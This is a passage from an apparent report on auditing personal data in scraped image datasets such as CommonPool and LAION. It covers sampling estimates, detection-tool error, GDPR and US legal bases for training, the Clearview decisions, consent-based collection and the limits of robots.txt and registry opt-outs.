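Because the sample is a random thousandth of the pool, the natural estimate for the whole pool is 168 × 1,000, or 168,000. A different random thousandth would have contained a slightly different number. For rare items, that number typically varies by about its own square root, here 13, and going 1.96 times that far in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval:

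$$1000 \times \left(168 \pm 1.96\sqrt{168}\right) \approx 143{,}000 \text{ to } 193{,}000$$

The interval in the paper's results, 142,000 to 194,000, is the same apart from rounding. The figure in the paper's introduction, "at least 136,000", matches the lower end of a wider interval, 136,000 to 200,000, which includes a standard correction for making four such estimates in one audit. The correction widens each interval because the more estimates an audit makes, the more likely it is that at least one is off by chance.

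The precision of the estimate depends on how many examples the auditor finds. With 168 examples, the margin of error is about 15% either way. For the 22 entries that gave someone's sexual orientation, it is about 42%, which means the whole pool contains roughly 13,000 to 31,000 such entries.

These margins cover only sampling error. They don't account for résumés in the sample that the team missed, and there must have been many. PaddleOCR misses about a third of legible words. Searching the captions instead of the images gave about 14,000 more matches, too many to check by hand. The last step also excluded real people whose profiles were private or who had none. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. The 805 résumés that looked genuine would scale up to 805,000, and the true number of real people's résumés among them probably lies between the two estimates.

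This figure is a lower bound on the number of images, but the number of people could be smaller. Twenty of the 168 résumés also appeared on other image-hosting sites. A small sample rarely reveals such repetition. If a picture occurs twice in the pool, a random sample of one thousandth of the pool has a one-in-a-million chance of including both copies. An auditor can therefore multiply the number of images in the sample by 1,000 to estimate the total in the pool, but can't estimate the number of different people this way.

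### What the detection tools miss

Presidio misses some personal data and wrongly flags other material, and an auditor can estimate the net effect of these errors by checking a random sample by hand. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, did this for a much narrower search, looking for pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, an earlier scraped dataset of 400 million English-language image-text pairs. Expectant parents like to share these pictures, which often show the mother's name, the hospital and the date.

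To find them, the team trained a classifier on about 4,000 example images and ran it on the whole dataset. It flagged 1,364 images. Removing duplicates left 1,045, and checking by hand left 833. The team then used OCR and Presidio to find names, locations, dates and phone numbers in these pictures, 677 in all. Eighteen pictures contained all four. Baby shower invitations were particularly revealing because guests need to know who is celebrating, where and when.

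Two of the researchers then read 200 of the pictures themselves and compared their notes with the software's output to estimate its precision (the share of detected items that are correct) and recall (the share of real items that it detects). Multiplying the number detected by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing the result by the recall adds back what the software missed. The last column of the table applies this correction to the researchers' figures.

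| Type of detail | Detected | Precision | Recall | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 228 | 0.62 | 0.35 | about 400 |
| Location | 120 | 0.50 | 0.67 | about 90 |
| Date or time | 299 | 0.70 | 0.60 | about 350 |
| Phone number | 30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | about 25 |

More than a third of the names Presidio detected were wrong, but it missed so many others that the real number of names is probably almost twice the number detected. The real number of locations is probably lower than the number detected. These estimates are inexact because the correction is based on only 200 pictures, but they show that an uncorrected count from a detection tool can be far too high or far too low. Some of the misses are hard to explain, for example that Presidio recognised "Chole" as a name but not "Jessica".

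The OCR may be part of the problem. Lohanimit and colleagues used Tesseract, which found only 18% of the words in Hong and colleagues' comparison. They enlarged small pictures, rotated tilted ones and had a vision-language model correct the output. These steps should help, but nobody has compared their pipeline with PaddleOCR on the same pictures.

Both audits were also mainly in English. This matters more for CommonPool, which comes from the whole web, than for LAION-400M, whose captions are in English. A German résumé headed "Lebenslauf" would not match any of Hong and colleagues' keywords. The résumés they confirmed came mostly from India and the United States, but an English search would favour those countries however many résumés from elsewhere the pool contained.

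### Links that die before the audit

Every image in CommonPool was online when the curators built the pool in early 2023. Two years later, 21.4% of the links in the sample, or 2.7 million, failed to download. The most common cause was a dead link, which accounted for 35.4% of the failures. The web server refused access in another 19.0%, although some of those images still opened in an ordinary browser. One site that supplied 0.4% of the sample now shows a login page.

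Because links fail over time, an audit covers only the images a new user can still download, while earlier users have fuller copies. If résumé links had failed at the average rate, the original pool would have held about 214,000 confirmed résumés, compared with the 168,000 still available. The real difference is probably smaller, because links whose captions mention résumés fail less often than average.

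For other kinds of personal data, the loss may be larger. Links whose captions mention invoices, credit cards or social security numbers fail slightly more often than average. The missing pictures also contained slightly more faces, according to face counts the curators had stored in the table. Hong and colleagues could make these comparisons because the captions and metadata stay in the table after a picture disappears, which also means that a caption giving someone's name and illness is still there as personal data when its link is dead.

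### Finding rare images

A random sample is the right tool for anything common enough to appear in it many times. For rare images it can fail completely. If the pool holds *N* images of some kind, the chance that a random thousandth contains none of them is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - 0.001)^N$$

If CommonPool contains 1,000 images of a certain kind, an auditor who perfectly searches a random thousandth of it has a 37% chance of finding none. The chance falls to 5% if the pool contains about 3,000. An auditor who finds none can therefore say only that the whole pool probably has fewer than 3,000 such images.

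A random thousandth of LAION-400M, for example, would have contained about one of the ultrasounds, so Lohanimit and colleagues searched the whole dataset. This was feasible because the dataset comes with precomputed CLIP features, lists of numbers that summarise each picture, so the classifier did not have to process the pictures themselves.

When an audit searches a whole collection, even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. On test images, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.41% of the pictures that were not pregnancy ultrasounds. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 5.6 million of the collection's 400 million images, but it flagged only 1,364 in total. The test rate was higher because the team had deliberately filled the test set with confusing cases, such as ultrasounds of other organs. An error rate from a test set does not reliably predict the error rate on a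 web collection unless the test images resemble that collection.

Finding out what a search has missed is even harder. Lohanimit and colleagues took a million images, looked at the 1,872 that the classifier had only narrowly rejected, and found no ultrasounds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier flagged only about three images per million. Even if it had missed a third as many ultrasounds as it found, a million images would contain about one missed ultrasound on average, and often none.

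Most US institutions are not allowed to look at child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to verify it, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. Researchers instead search for it with perceptual hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of images that authorities or child-protection groups have already identified. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known system. David Thiel led a search of this kind in LAION-5B, which has more than five billion image-text pairs and overlaps heavily with CommonPool, and published it in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

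Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, reports hundreds of known child abuse images. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) puts the total at more than 1,000 and adds that the team checked only part of the dataset. Fingerprints of known images also cannot detect new ones, so the true number is almost certainly higher. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, temporarily withdrew it because of the finding.

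### Searches that cannot be scaled up

Some disturbing evidence about scraped datasets comes from targeted searches. Human Rights Watch reported finding 190 photographs of Australian children in LAION-5B (*Australia*, 2024). One showed two boys aged 3 and 4, with a caption giving their full names, their ages and their preschool in Perth. The researchers could not find this information elsewhere on the internet. A month earlier, the group had found at least 170 links to photographs and details of Brazilian children, according to *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials* (Roytburg, 2024).

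Human Rights Watch found 190 photographs of Australian children after examining less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 entries. Its researchers called 190 a likely undercount, and they were surely right, but nobody can work out by how much. The count can't be scaled up as in the résumé example because the entries were evidently not a random sample. People searching for Australian children will find them at a far higher rate than they occur in the dataset. Scaling up would give at least 190 million photographs of Australian children, in a country of about 27 million people.

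The medical photographs in LAION-5B were discovered in a similar way, when a patient found their own. One such case proves that the dataset contains these pictures, but it doesn't show how many other patients' photographs are in it.

Several of the children's photographs came from sources that someone had tried to keep private. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it would not appear in YouTube's search results. A picture that is reachable on the web can still be confidential, as the medical photographs and the traced social security number also show. Yet dataset documentation commonly treats public availability as assurance that nothing is confidential. *MONET* (2026), a large scraped dataset for training image generators, answers "No" to the question of whether it might contain confidential material, because its pictures all come from public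 web sources or are synthetic. Its makers do say that the pictures may include identifiable people, and they publish model-generated estimates of age, gender and skin tone for auditing.

LAION confirmed to Human Rights Watch that the photographs were in the dataset, promised to remove them, and disputed that models trained on it could reproduce personal data verbatim. The last point addresses only the risk of leakage from models, since everyone who had downloaded the dataset already had the boys' names and the name of their preschool.

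### Handling what an audit uncovers

An auditor who downloads a scraped dataset makes another copy of the personal data in it. If the dataset contains child sexual abuse images, downloading it can be a crime. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all of LAION-5B had these images unless they "took some extraordinary measures to stop it". Even a random thousandth of that dataset would probably contain at least one of the images his team identified. It would be sensible to take legal advice and arrange fingerprint matching before anyone opens the pictures.

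Checking by hand is also intrusive. To confirm the 168 résumés, Hong and colleagues looked up the people named in them and compared their profiles with the résumés, which those people had never meant the researchers to see. The search made the estimate more convincing, but stopping at the 805 résumés that looked genuine would have spared those people the intrusion. The university's ethics board did not consider the study human subjects research because the data came from the web, so the team had to set most of its own limits.

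The researchers who audited DataComp kept the images on a secure server and published mostly totals. For the examples in the paper, they hid faces, reworded captions and deliberately added false details, then searched for the altered text to make sure it didn't lead back to the original. An outsider could copy their method to hunt for personal data, but they argue that publishing it adds little risk because users had already downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

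### From the pool to a filtered subset

The CommonPool figures don't directly measure DataComp-1B, the filtered ninth of CommonPool that Wang and colleagues used to train ΔCLIP. If filtering kept résumés at the same rate as other pictures, DataComp-1B would contain about 18,000 of the estimated 168,000 résumés in CommonPool. But filters select pictures by their content and captions. Clearly captioned résumés might be kept more often than the average picture, or a filter that favors photographs might remove nearly all résumés.

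Filtering or enlarging a collection can also make it worse in some respects. Abeba Birhane and co-authors audited two collections and found a higher proportion of hateful and toxic content in LAION-2B than in the much smaller LAION-400M, as Lohanimit and colleagues summarise. Rates from one collection are therefore unreliable for another, even when both come from Common Crawl. Researchers have also paid less attention to the subsets that developers actually use. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) makes this point about LAION-Aesthetics, which a model selected for visual appeal. Stability AI used this subset to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion.

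An auditor could quickly check DataComp-1B by looking up which of the 168 confirmed résumés are still in it. If the filter had kept résumés at the same rate as other images, about 18 would remain, and a count that small has a margin of error of nearly 50% either way. A new random sample of 12.8 million pairs from DataComp-1B would give a better answer. It would cover almost 1% of the subset instead of 0.1%, so it would also be much more likely to contain rare images.

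## Checking the legal basis for using scraped images

Once an audit has found people in a scraped dataset, the developer has to check whether the images are personal data, whether a given law applies to the developer, what legal ground permits training on them, and which duties follow. Statutes and court judgments on these questions are binding. Regulators' opinions and guidance show how regulators are likely to apply the law, but a court can disagree with them. Hong and colleagues' legal analysis of CommonPool is non-binding scholarly argument.

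Suppose a company laboratory in Lyon that writes software for delivery vehicles wants a classifier that recognises road signs even with stickers on them. It plans to train the classifier on CommonPool, which contains Maria's wedding portrait.

### Why a public photograph is still protected

Maria's portrait is still personal data after the studio has published it. The GDPR defines personal data without regard to secrecy and has no general exemption for public information. Each new use needs its own justification, so the studio's right to show the portrait on its website does not cover the laboratory's training run. Publication still matters when the laboratory has to judge what Maria could reasonably expect, and when it considers one exception for sensitive data.

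The GDPR does not apply to anonymous images, but the standard for anonymity is high. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the laboratory or by anyone else. Hong and colleagues point out that blurring a face does little if the caption still names the person.

### Who has to comply

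The GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. CommonPool's curators may be controllers for building the pool, and the laboratory becomes one when it downloads the images for its own purpose. CommonPool's open licence does not give the laboratory a legal basis for processing personal data, because it covers only the table of links. Even a licence for the images themselves would settle copyright but not data protection.

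Because the laboratory is in France, the GDPR applies to it whatever its size. An organisation outside the EU must comply if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Hong and colleagues argue that continuous scraping and analysis of European websites could count as monitoring. Their argument is more convincing for a company that tracks faces than for a road-sign laboratory in Texas with no European customers.

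### The legitimate-interest test

The laboratory cannot ask everyone in CommonPool for consent, so its realistic legal basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. A controller relying on this basis must meet three legally binding conditions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, explained how it would apply them to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

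**A legitimate interest** must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives improving threat detection in an information system as one possible example. "Recognising altered road signs in vehicles we are now building" should qualify, but "future AI research" is probably too vague.

The necessity test requires that using the pictures serves that interest and that no less intrusive method would. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a model trained without it would serve the same purpose. The laboratory's case for necessity is weak because it could photograph road signs from its own vehicles and remove passers-by from the images.

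**Balance.** The interests and rights of the people pictured must not outweigh the laboratory's interest. The EDPB's factors include how private the data is, how many people it concerns, whether they are children, and whether they could reasonably expect this use. Maria did not post the portrait, has no connection with the laboratory and may not know that the picture is online. A line about AI training in the laboratory's privacy policy would not change what she could expect. In the laboratory's favour, the finished classifier only names road signs, so it is unlikely to affect her directly.

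Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test, but the EDPB does not count measures that the GDPR already requires. Its examples of additional measures include excluding especially intrusive websites and waiting between collection and training so that people have time to object. Hong and colleagues think anyone who uses all of CommonPool may fail the test because of its sensitive contents. A filtered selection of street scenes would be much more likely to pass.

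The French regulator, CNIL, would supervise this laboratory. In its June 2025 guidance, CNIL accepts that scraping for AI training can rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis if developers take precautions. They should decide in advance what data they need, filter out unnecessary kinds of data, promptly delete irrelevant data that gets through, and avoid sites that use technical signals to refuse scraping. A laboratory using CommonPool can do some of this before it downloads any pictures, by searching the captions for road signs and removing links to unsuitable sites.

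### Whether a robustness gain makes the collection necessary

The need for scraped images is harder to judge when the alternatives work almost as well. On CIFAR-10, models trained with generated images or a well-chosen fifth of the scraped images came within two percentage points of the robust accuracy achieved with the full scraped set. Whether such a small difference justifies using more personal data depends on how closely an alternative must match the full set's performance.

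The EDPB compares the planned use with less intrusive methods that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". Read strictly, this means a developer could defend a larger scraped set by pointing to any measurable gain. An older opinion that the EDPB cites requires less of the alternative. In *Huber*, a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice wrote of the alternative that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". Such opinions do not bind the court, but this one fits the idea of necessity better, because if a smaller set already meets the safety target, it is hard to call the remaining pictures necessary.

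The developer of a general model like ΔCLIP has a stronger case for needing scraped images than the road-sign laboratory, because nobody has shown that generated images could replace DataComp-1B. But the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, so a developer that has never tested a smaller set will struggle to prove that it needed the larger one. The developer also has to justify the whole download, even if it trains on only a fifth of the pictures. The public benefit of safer vehicles cannot make up for failing the necessity condition, because each condition must be met separately and that benefit belongs in the balancing test.

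### Sensitive data and research

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data that reveals such things as health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not an exception. One exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". It cannot cover CommonPool's picture of the unconscious child in a hospital bed if a news site or blog published it. Even where people posted such details themselves, Hong and colleagues consider the exception a grey area, because those people had a particular audience in mind.

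Article 9 also covers biometric data used to identify someone. Hong and colleagues call every face image in CommonPool biometric data, but under recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. Training a road-sign classifier does not involve such processing. Captions that name people's illnesses or religions are still a problem, and the current law has no general exception for small or accidental amounts of such data.

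The GDPR gives research some leeway. A later scientific use can count as compatible with the original purpose, and Article 9 lets researchers process sensitive data when the research requires it and EU or national law provides for it with safeguards. Researchers still need a legal basis under Article 6, and people keep many of their rights. Hong and colleagues think a university might qualify for the research exception, but a company training a product probably would not.

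### Duties that come with the data

Every controller must practise data minimisation, which means that the personal data it holds must be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires. A laboratory training a model to recognise road signs does not need a stranger's résumé, and it cannot justify keeping one on the grounds that it was scraped along with the other images.

The laboratory must also tell people that it holds their data. If contacting them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, the GDPR allows a public notice instead. LAION published one for its image dataset, with an email address for removal requests. The EDPB insists that scrapers meet every requirement of this exception before relying on it.

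Large-scale processing likely to put people at high risk calls for a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the planned safeguards. The laboratory must also secure its copy. If hackers stole the images of credit cards and passports in the pool, the laboratory could have to notify people it cannot contact. People can also object, ask what the laboratory holds about them, and request deletion, all of which is hard to handle in a collection this large.

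### When a trained model still contains personal data

In the EDPB's opinion, the GDPR may still apply to the model after the laboratory has trained it and deleted the pictures. It stops applying only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone using reasonable means could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. This must hold for every person in the training set.

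The EDPB expects more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use. It lists evidence that regulators may consider, including how the developer chose its sources, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attack tested. A classifier that outputs only the names of road signs should qualify as anonymous more easily than an image generator, but its limited output alone does not prove that it is anonymous.

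Even if a model is anonymous, that does not make the earlier collection of images lawful. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the later operation of an anonymous model, even if the laboratory trained it unlawfully. Regulators can still act on the collection and training by fining the laboratory or ordering it to delete some or all of the dataset, or even the model, if that is proportionate.

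The buyer of a finished model has a duty of its own if the model retains personal data. The EDPB expects the buyer to check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. A buyer that ignores a published ruling against the model's developer would struggle to defend its own use of the model.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its Article 88c would have confirmed in the GDPR that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor replied in February 2026 that the addition was unnecessary.

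The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position twice. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that the Council had rejected the article in its draft. Companies then complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that mentioning legitimate interests only in the preamble would leave them without legal certainty. On 21 October the Council agreed a position that restored the AI provision as Article 88bis, and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

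Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the new text as keeping the balancing test because it refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb instead warns that companies' interests would automatically prevail whenever they use data "in the context of AI". Cornelißen's reading fits the reference to Article 6(1)(f) better, but noyb is right that the safeguards the Council added, such as the right to object, already exist.

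For scraped pictures, the provision on sensitive data may matter more. Cornelißen reports that the Council would tolerate such data when it ends up in a training set incidentally. A developer that finds it would have to delete it or, where technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would help a laboratory that had filtered carefully and missed a few captions, but not one that collected health data on purpose.

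None of this is law yet. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. According to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two negotiate a final text. In late 2026, the laboratory must still follow the current GDPR.

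### Public data in California and Oregon

American law is less strict about public information. California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act both exclude "publicly available" information from their definitions of personal data. A picture that counts as publicly available is therefore exempt from the whole statute, including duties such as disclosing its use and deleting it on request.

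California's statute applies to for-profit businesses that operate there and meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above about $25 million. Oregon's has no revenue threshold and covers organisations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, including many nonprofits since 2025.

The exemption does not cover everything visible online. To use it in California, a business needs a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made the information public or that it came from widely distributed media. Information shared with a restricted audience does not qualify, and neither does biometric information collected without the person's knowledge. Oregon's wording on information that people publish themselves is similar. If Maria lived in Oregon, a developer could not rely on that wording for her portrait, because the studio published it, and would have to argue that the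 studio's website counts as widely distributed media.

Hong and colleagues argue that an automated scraper can never form a reasonable basis, because it does not check who posted a picture or why. This is a strong objection to claiming the exemption for all of CommonPool, but a reasonable basis need not require checking every picture by hand. A developer that took only press photographs from open news sites would have a better claim, and Hong and colleagues accept that parts of the pool may qualify. They cite no court ruling that settles the question for training sets.

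They also point out that Oregon requires consent for using sensitive data, which includes any personal data about a child, and they would apply this to pictures scraped from public websites. The requirement covers only pictures that fall outside the exemption, because exempt information is not personal data. Many children's pictures are probably not exempt, because someone other than the child posted them.

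### How far the Clearview decisions reach

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the web, computed a biometric code for each face, and sold police a search engine that takes a picture of a stranger and returns matching pictures with links to where they appeared. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French regulator, CNIL, found that Clearview had no legal basis, partly because people who put photographs online did not expect police to search them by face.

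The company argued that European law did not apply to it. In Britain, a tribunal agreed in 2023 and overturned a £7.5 million fine, but a higher tribunal ruled in the regulator's favour on jurisdiction in 2025.

These decisions are binding on Clearview and show how regulators treat the defence that pictures were already public. Like Clearview, the road-sign laboratory takes strangers' pictures in bulk without telling them. But Clearview keeps each face linked to its source and exists to identify people, which brings it under the rules on biometric data, while the laboratory's model outputs only the names of signs. Hong and colleagues take the case as a sign that mass scraping of faces is unacceptable. The case supports that conclusion for face recognition, but it does not settle whether a laboratory with no interest in identifying people can pass the balancing test.

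A dataset curator falls somewhere in between. People who download its table of links might train harmless classifiers or build a face-search engine, and the curator has little control over which they do.

### The developers' case and the critics' reply

Developers argue that training uses pictures to learn general patterns, not to learn about any one person. They also argue that asking millions of strangers for permission is impossible and that unclear rules could drive the work out of Europe. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported adding a legitimate-interest basis for AI to the GDPR. There is also a safety argument for robust models, since the people in the pictures may themselves benefit from vehicles whose vision systems cannot be misled by a sticker.

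In *The Great Scrape* (2024), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every basic principle of privacy law, including consent, transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation. Information can be technically public but hard to gather, and people have relied on that difficulty, which scraping removes. Solove and Hartzog see the impossibility of getting consent at this scale as a reason to question scraping so much data.

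They would allow scraping where it serves the public interest and comes with safeguards, rather than ban it completely, because journalism and research also use it. Safer road-sign recognition could plausibly meet that standard, but copying 12.8 billion pictures for this purpose would be much harder to defend, since the laboratory's own vehicles pass road signs every day and could photograph them.

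## Handling consent, opt-outs and deletion requests

A developer that relies on legitimate interests instead of consent still has to handle objections from people who don't want to be in the training set. How well it can do so depends mostly on who has to act. If the curator asks permission before collecting images, the curator does the work and leaves out anyone who doesn't answer. An opt-out includes people by default, and usually only the website's operator can refuse. Once a dataset is public, the person pictured has to find their own photograph among billions and ask for its removal, and strangers may already have copies by then.

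### Asking people first

Sony AI, the electronics company's research arm, asked people for consent before collecting their images. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting collection, FHIBE, which has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony built it to test vision models for bias, not to train them.

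Sony used three outside companies to recruit people online to send in photographs of themselves. Everyone who posed in a picture, including friends, had to sign a consent form describing how Sony would use and share the data. Only adults could take part, and they had to pass a short English test because the forms were in English. Sony told the recruiters not to reward referrals or coach people through signing up, so that nobody would feel rushed into consenting. The recruiters had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the time a task took, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum.

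Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then deletes their picture and, where possible, replaces it with one of a similar person. It can do this only in the version it distributes, so whether the picture is removed from copies already downloaded depends on whoever holds them.

The team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. It rejected 5,855 because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person pictured. Xiang and colleagues suspect that decent pay attracted some of these submissions. When a reviewer searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining people, 14 turned up. People may submit pictures they have also posted elsewhere, so these matches don't prove fraud, but they do show that a signed form isn't enough to establish consent.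 Including about $450,000 in fixed costs for checking, legal work and software, each published picture cost roughly $74, not counting the time of 25 Sony staff.

CommonPool has about 1.2 million times as many pictures as FHIBE. At FHIBE's price of $10.75 per picture, a collection the size of DataComp-1B, with 1.4 billion pictures, would cost about $15 billion. The half million extra images that Carmon and colleagues used for robust self-training would cost $5.4 million. These figures overestimate the cost for most robust training, because FHIBE's price includes detailed descriptions of each picture and recruiting participants from underrepresented groups. Xiang and colleagues mention GeoDE, a collection without human subjects, which cost $1.08 per image. At that price, half a million pictures would cost about $540,000, which a company making vehicle software could plausibly afford. Nobody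 has shown how to pay for consent for a general model like ΔCLIP.

Consented pictures are also less varied. People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and centered in the frame, and many models scored better on it than on scraped test collections. A model trained only on such pictures might do worse on unusual ones, so a team that replaces scraped images with consented ones should test the model on unusual pictures.

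### What a website owner can refuse

Opt-outs take the developer far less work than obtaining consent. The oldest opt-out is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. It lists crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, and the parts of the site each should avoid. An owner who objects to AI training might use it to refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

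A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up their own websites to test which crawlers obeyed the file. Those of most large AI companies did, as did CCBot, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not. In a similar experiment, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested four versions of the file, from nearly open to closed for certain bots, and found that compliance depended on the type of bot.

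An opt-out can come too late even when the crawler obeys it, as happened with CommonPool. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, respects robots.txt, but CommonPool's curators used Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and OpenAI did not announce its own crawler, GPTBot, until August 2023. Site owners could have blocked CCBot earlier, but few did. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) traced the websites behind three large text collections also drawn from Common Crawl. Sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler supplied about 1% of the text in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. Sites that began blocking crawlers in this period were too late to keep their image addresses out of CommonPool.

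The refusal could still take effect when a dataset user downloads the pictures, because the download script visits every address again. According to Hong and colleagues, however, the script does not check robots.txt. It checks for a tag that the server can send with each image. Malwarebytes' *Is it OK to train an AI on your images, without permission?* lists the tags that img2dataset, the program behind the script, obeys by default. They include "noindex", an older instruction to search engines, and "noai" and "noimageai", which *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) traces to the art-sharing site DeviantArt in November 2022. Anyone running the program can turn this check off with one setting.

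In Hong and colleagues' sample of 12.8 million entries, such tags blocked about 51,000 downloads, or 0.4%. They also save site owners little bandwidth, because a crawler has to request a file before it can read the tag, according to MDN's *X-Robots-Tag header*.

The program's developers told Hong and colleagues that checking robots.txt would be impractical. Spawning, a company that runs an opt-out registry, agrees in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* that checking it for a billion links would take a lot of time and computing. The excuse is weak because one file covers a whole site, so the program could reuse the result for every picture there. The problem is harder when Maria's portrait is on a delivery company's server, because a program that checked robots.txt there would miss a refusal on the studio's own website.

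Publishers often put their refusals in places that img2dataset doesn't check. For *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, examined 502 publishers. It found that 12.6% refuse img2dataset by name in robots.txt, while only one used noai or a similar tag. IPTC also supports a "no data mining" field inside the image file, which can stay with the image when someone copies it, but a developer has to download and open the image to find it.

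### How many sites refuse, and who decides

Estimates of how many sites refuse depend heavily on which sites are examined. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the world's most visited websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million ordinary sites in five European countries, plus a random sample of registered Slovak domains.

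| Sites | Signal counted | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 news publishers (IPTC) | CCBot refused | 41.3% |
| 1,000 most visited sites, 2025 | GPTBot refused | 25.2% |
| 1 million most visited sites, 2025 | GPTBot refused | 10.6% |
| Czech sites listed by Common Crawl, 2026 | Any AI-training opt-out | 3.8% |
| German sites listed by Common Crawl, 2026 | Any AI-training opt-out | 0.7% |
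| Random sample of Slovak domains, 2026 | Any AI-training opt-out | 4.3% |

Lawenda also identified who wrote each refusal. The Czech rate is high mainly because of Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, it began adding a line against AI training to its customers' robots.txt files unless they chose otherwise. Without Shoptet's standard file, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. When a hosting company switches refusals on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites have them, compared with at most 2.1% when owners must switch them on themselves. Most owners evidently leave the setting alone, so neither a refusal nor its absence is good evidence of what an owner wants.

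Counts based on Common Crawl are also too low, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear in its records. Common Crawl's list of Slovak sites gave a rate of 2.9%, about a third below the rate in the random sample.

Many people who want to refuse scraping don't know how or aren't able to. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those artists said they would probably use it. The team also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites. Of the eight most common hosting services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file directly. Squarespace offered a setting to refuse AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists used it.

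Some owners state their refusal only in their terms of service, which crawlers rarely read. In Longpre and colleagues' random sample of websites, 15.7% had restrictive terms, while 3.4% had a robots.txt file that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler. Other owners list the wrong crawler names in robots.txt. On 4.5% of sites, the file listed crawlers that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but omitted ClaudeBot, the one it documents.

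Even if all of these owners set the right signals, they would be expressing only their own wishes. Maria owns neither the studio's website nor the copyright in her portrait, so she can't use robots.txt or image tags to refuse. She would have to persuade the studio to act for her.

### A registry for individual pictures

Spawning's Do Not Train Registry lets people opt individual images out of AI training, including images on websites they don't control. Users search LAION-5B through a site called Have I Been Trained? and select images to add to the registry. Spawning also accepts opt-outs for whole websites. Participating developers check each image's URL against the registry just before downloading, so an opt-out can take effect years after the dataset was compiled. Hugging Face has connected Spawning's tool to CommonPool's page.

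Each entry covers one image address, so if a blog has copied Maria's portrait from the studio, she has to find and register the copy separately. She also has to know that scraped datasets exist and might include her.

Few people have opted out on their own. Spawning's registry held 80 million opt-outs by March 2023, but Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that only about 40,000 came through the search site. Platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock supplied the rest. Stability AI had promised to leave these pictures out of Stable Diffusion 3, though The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* puts them at only about 3% of the LAION images used to train Stable Diffusion.

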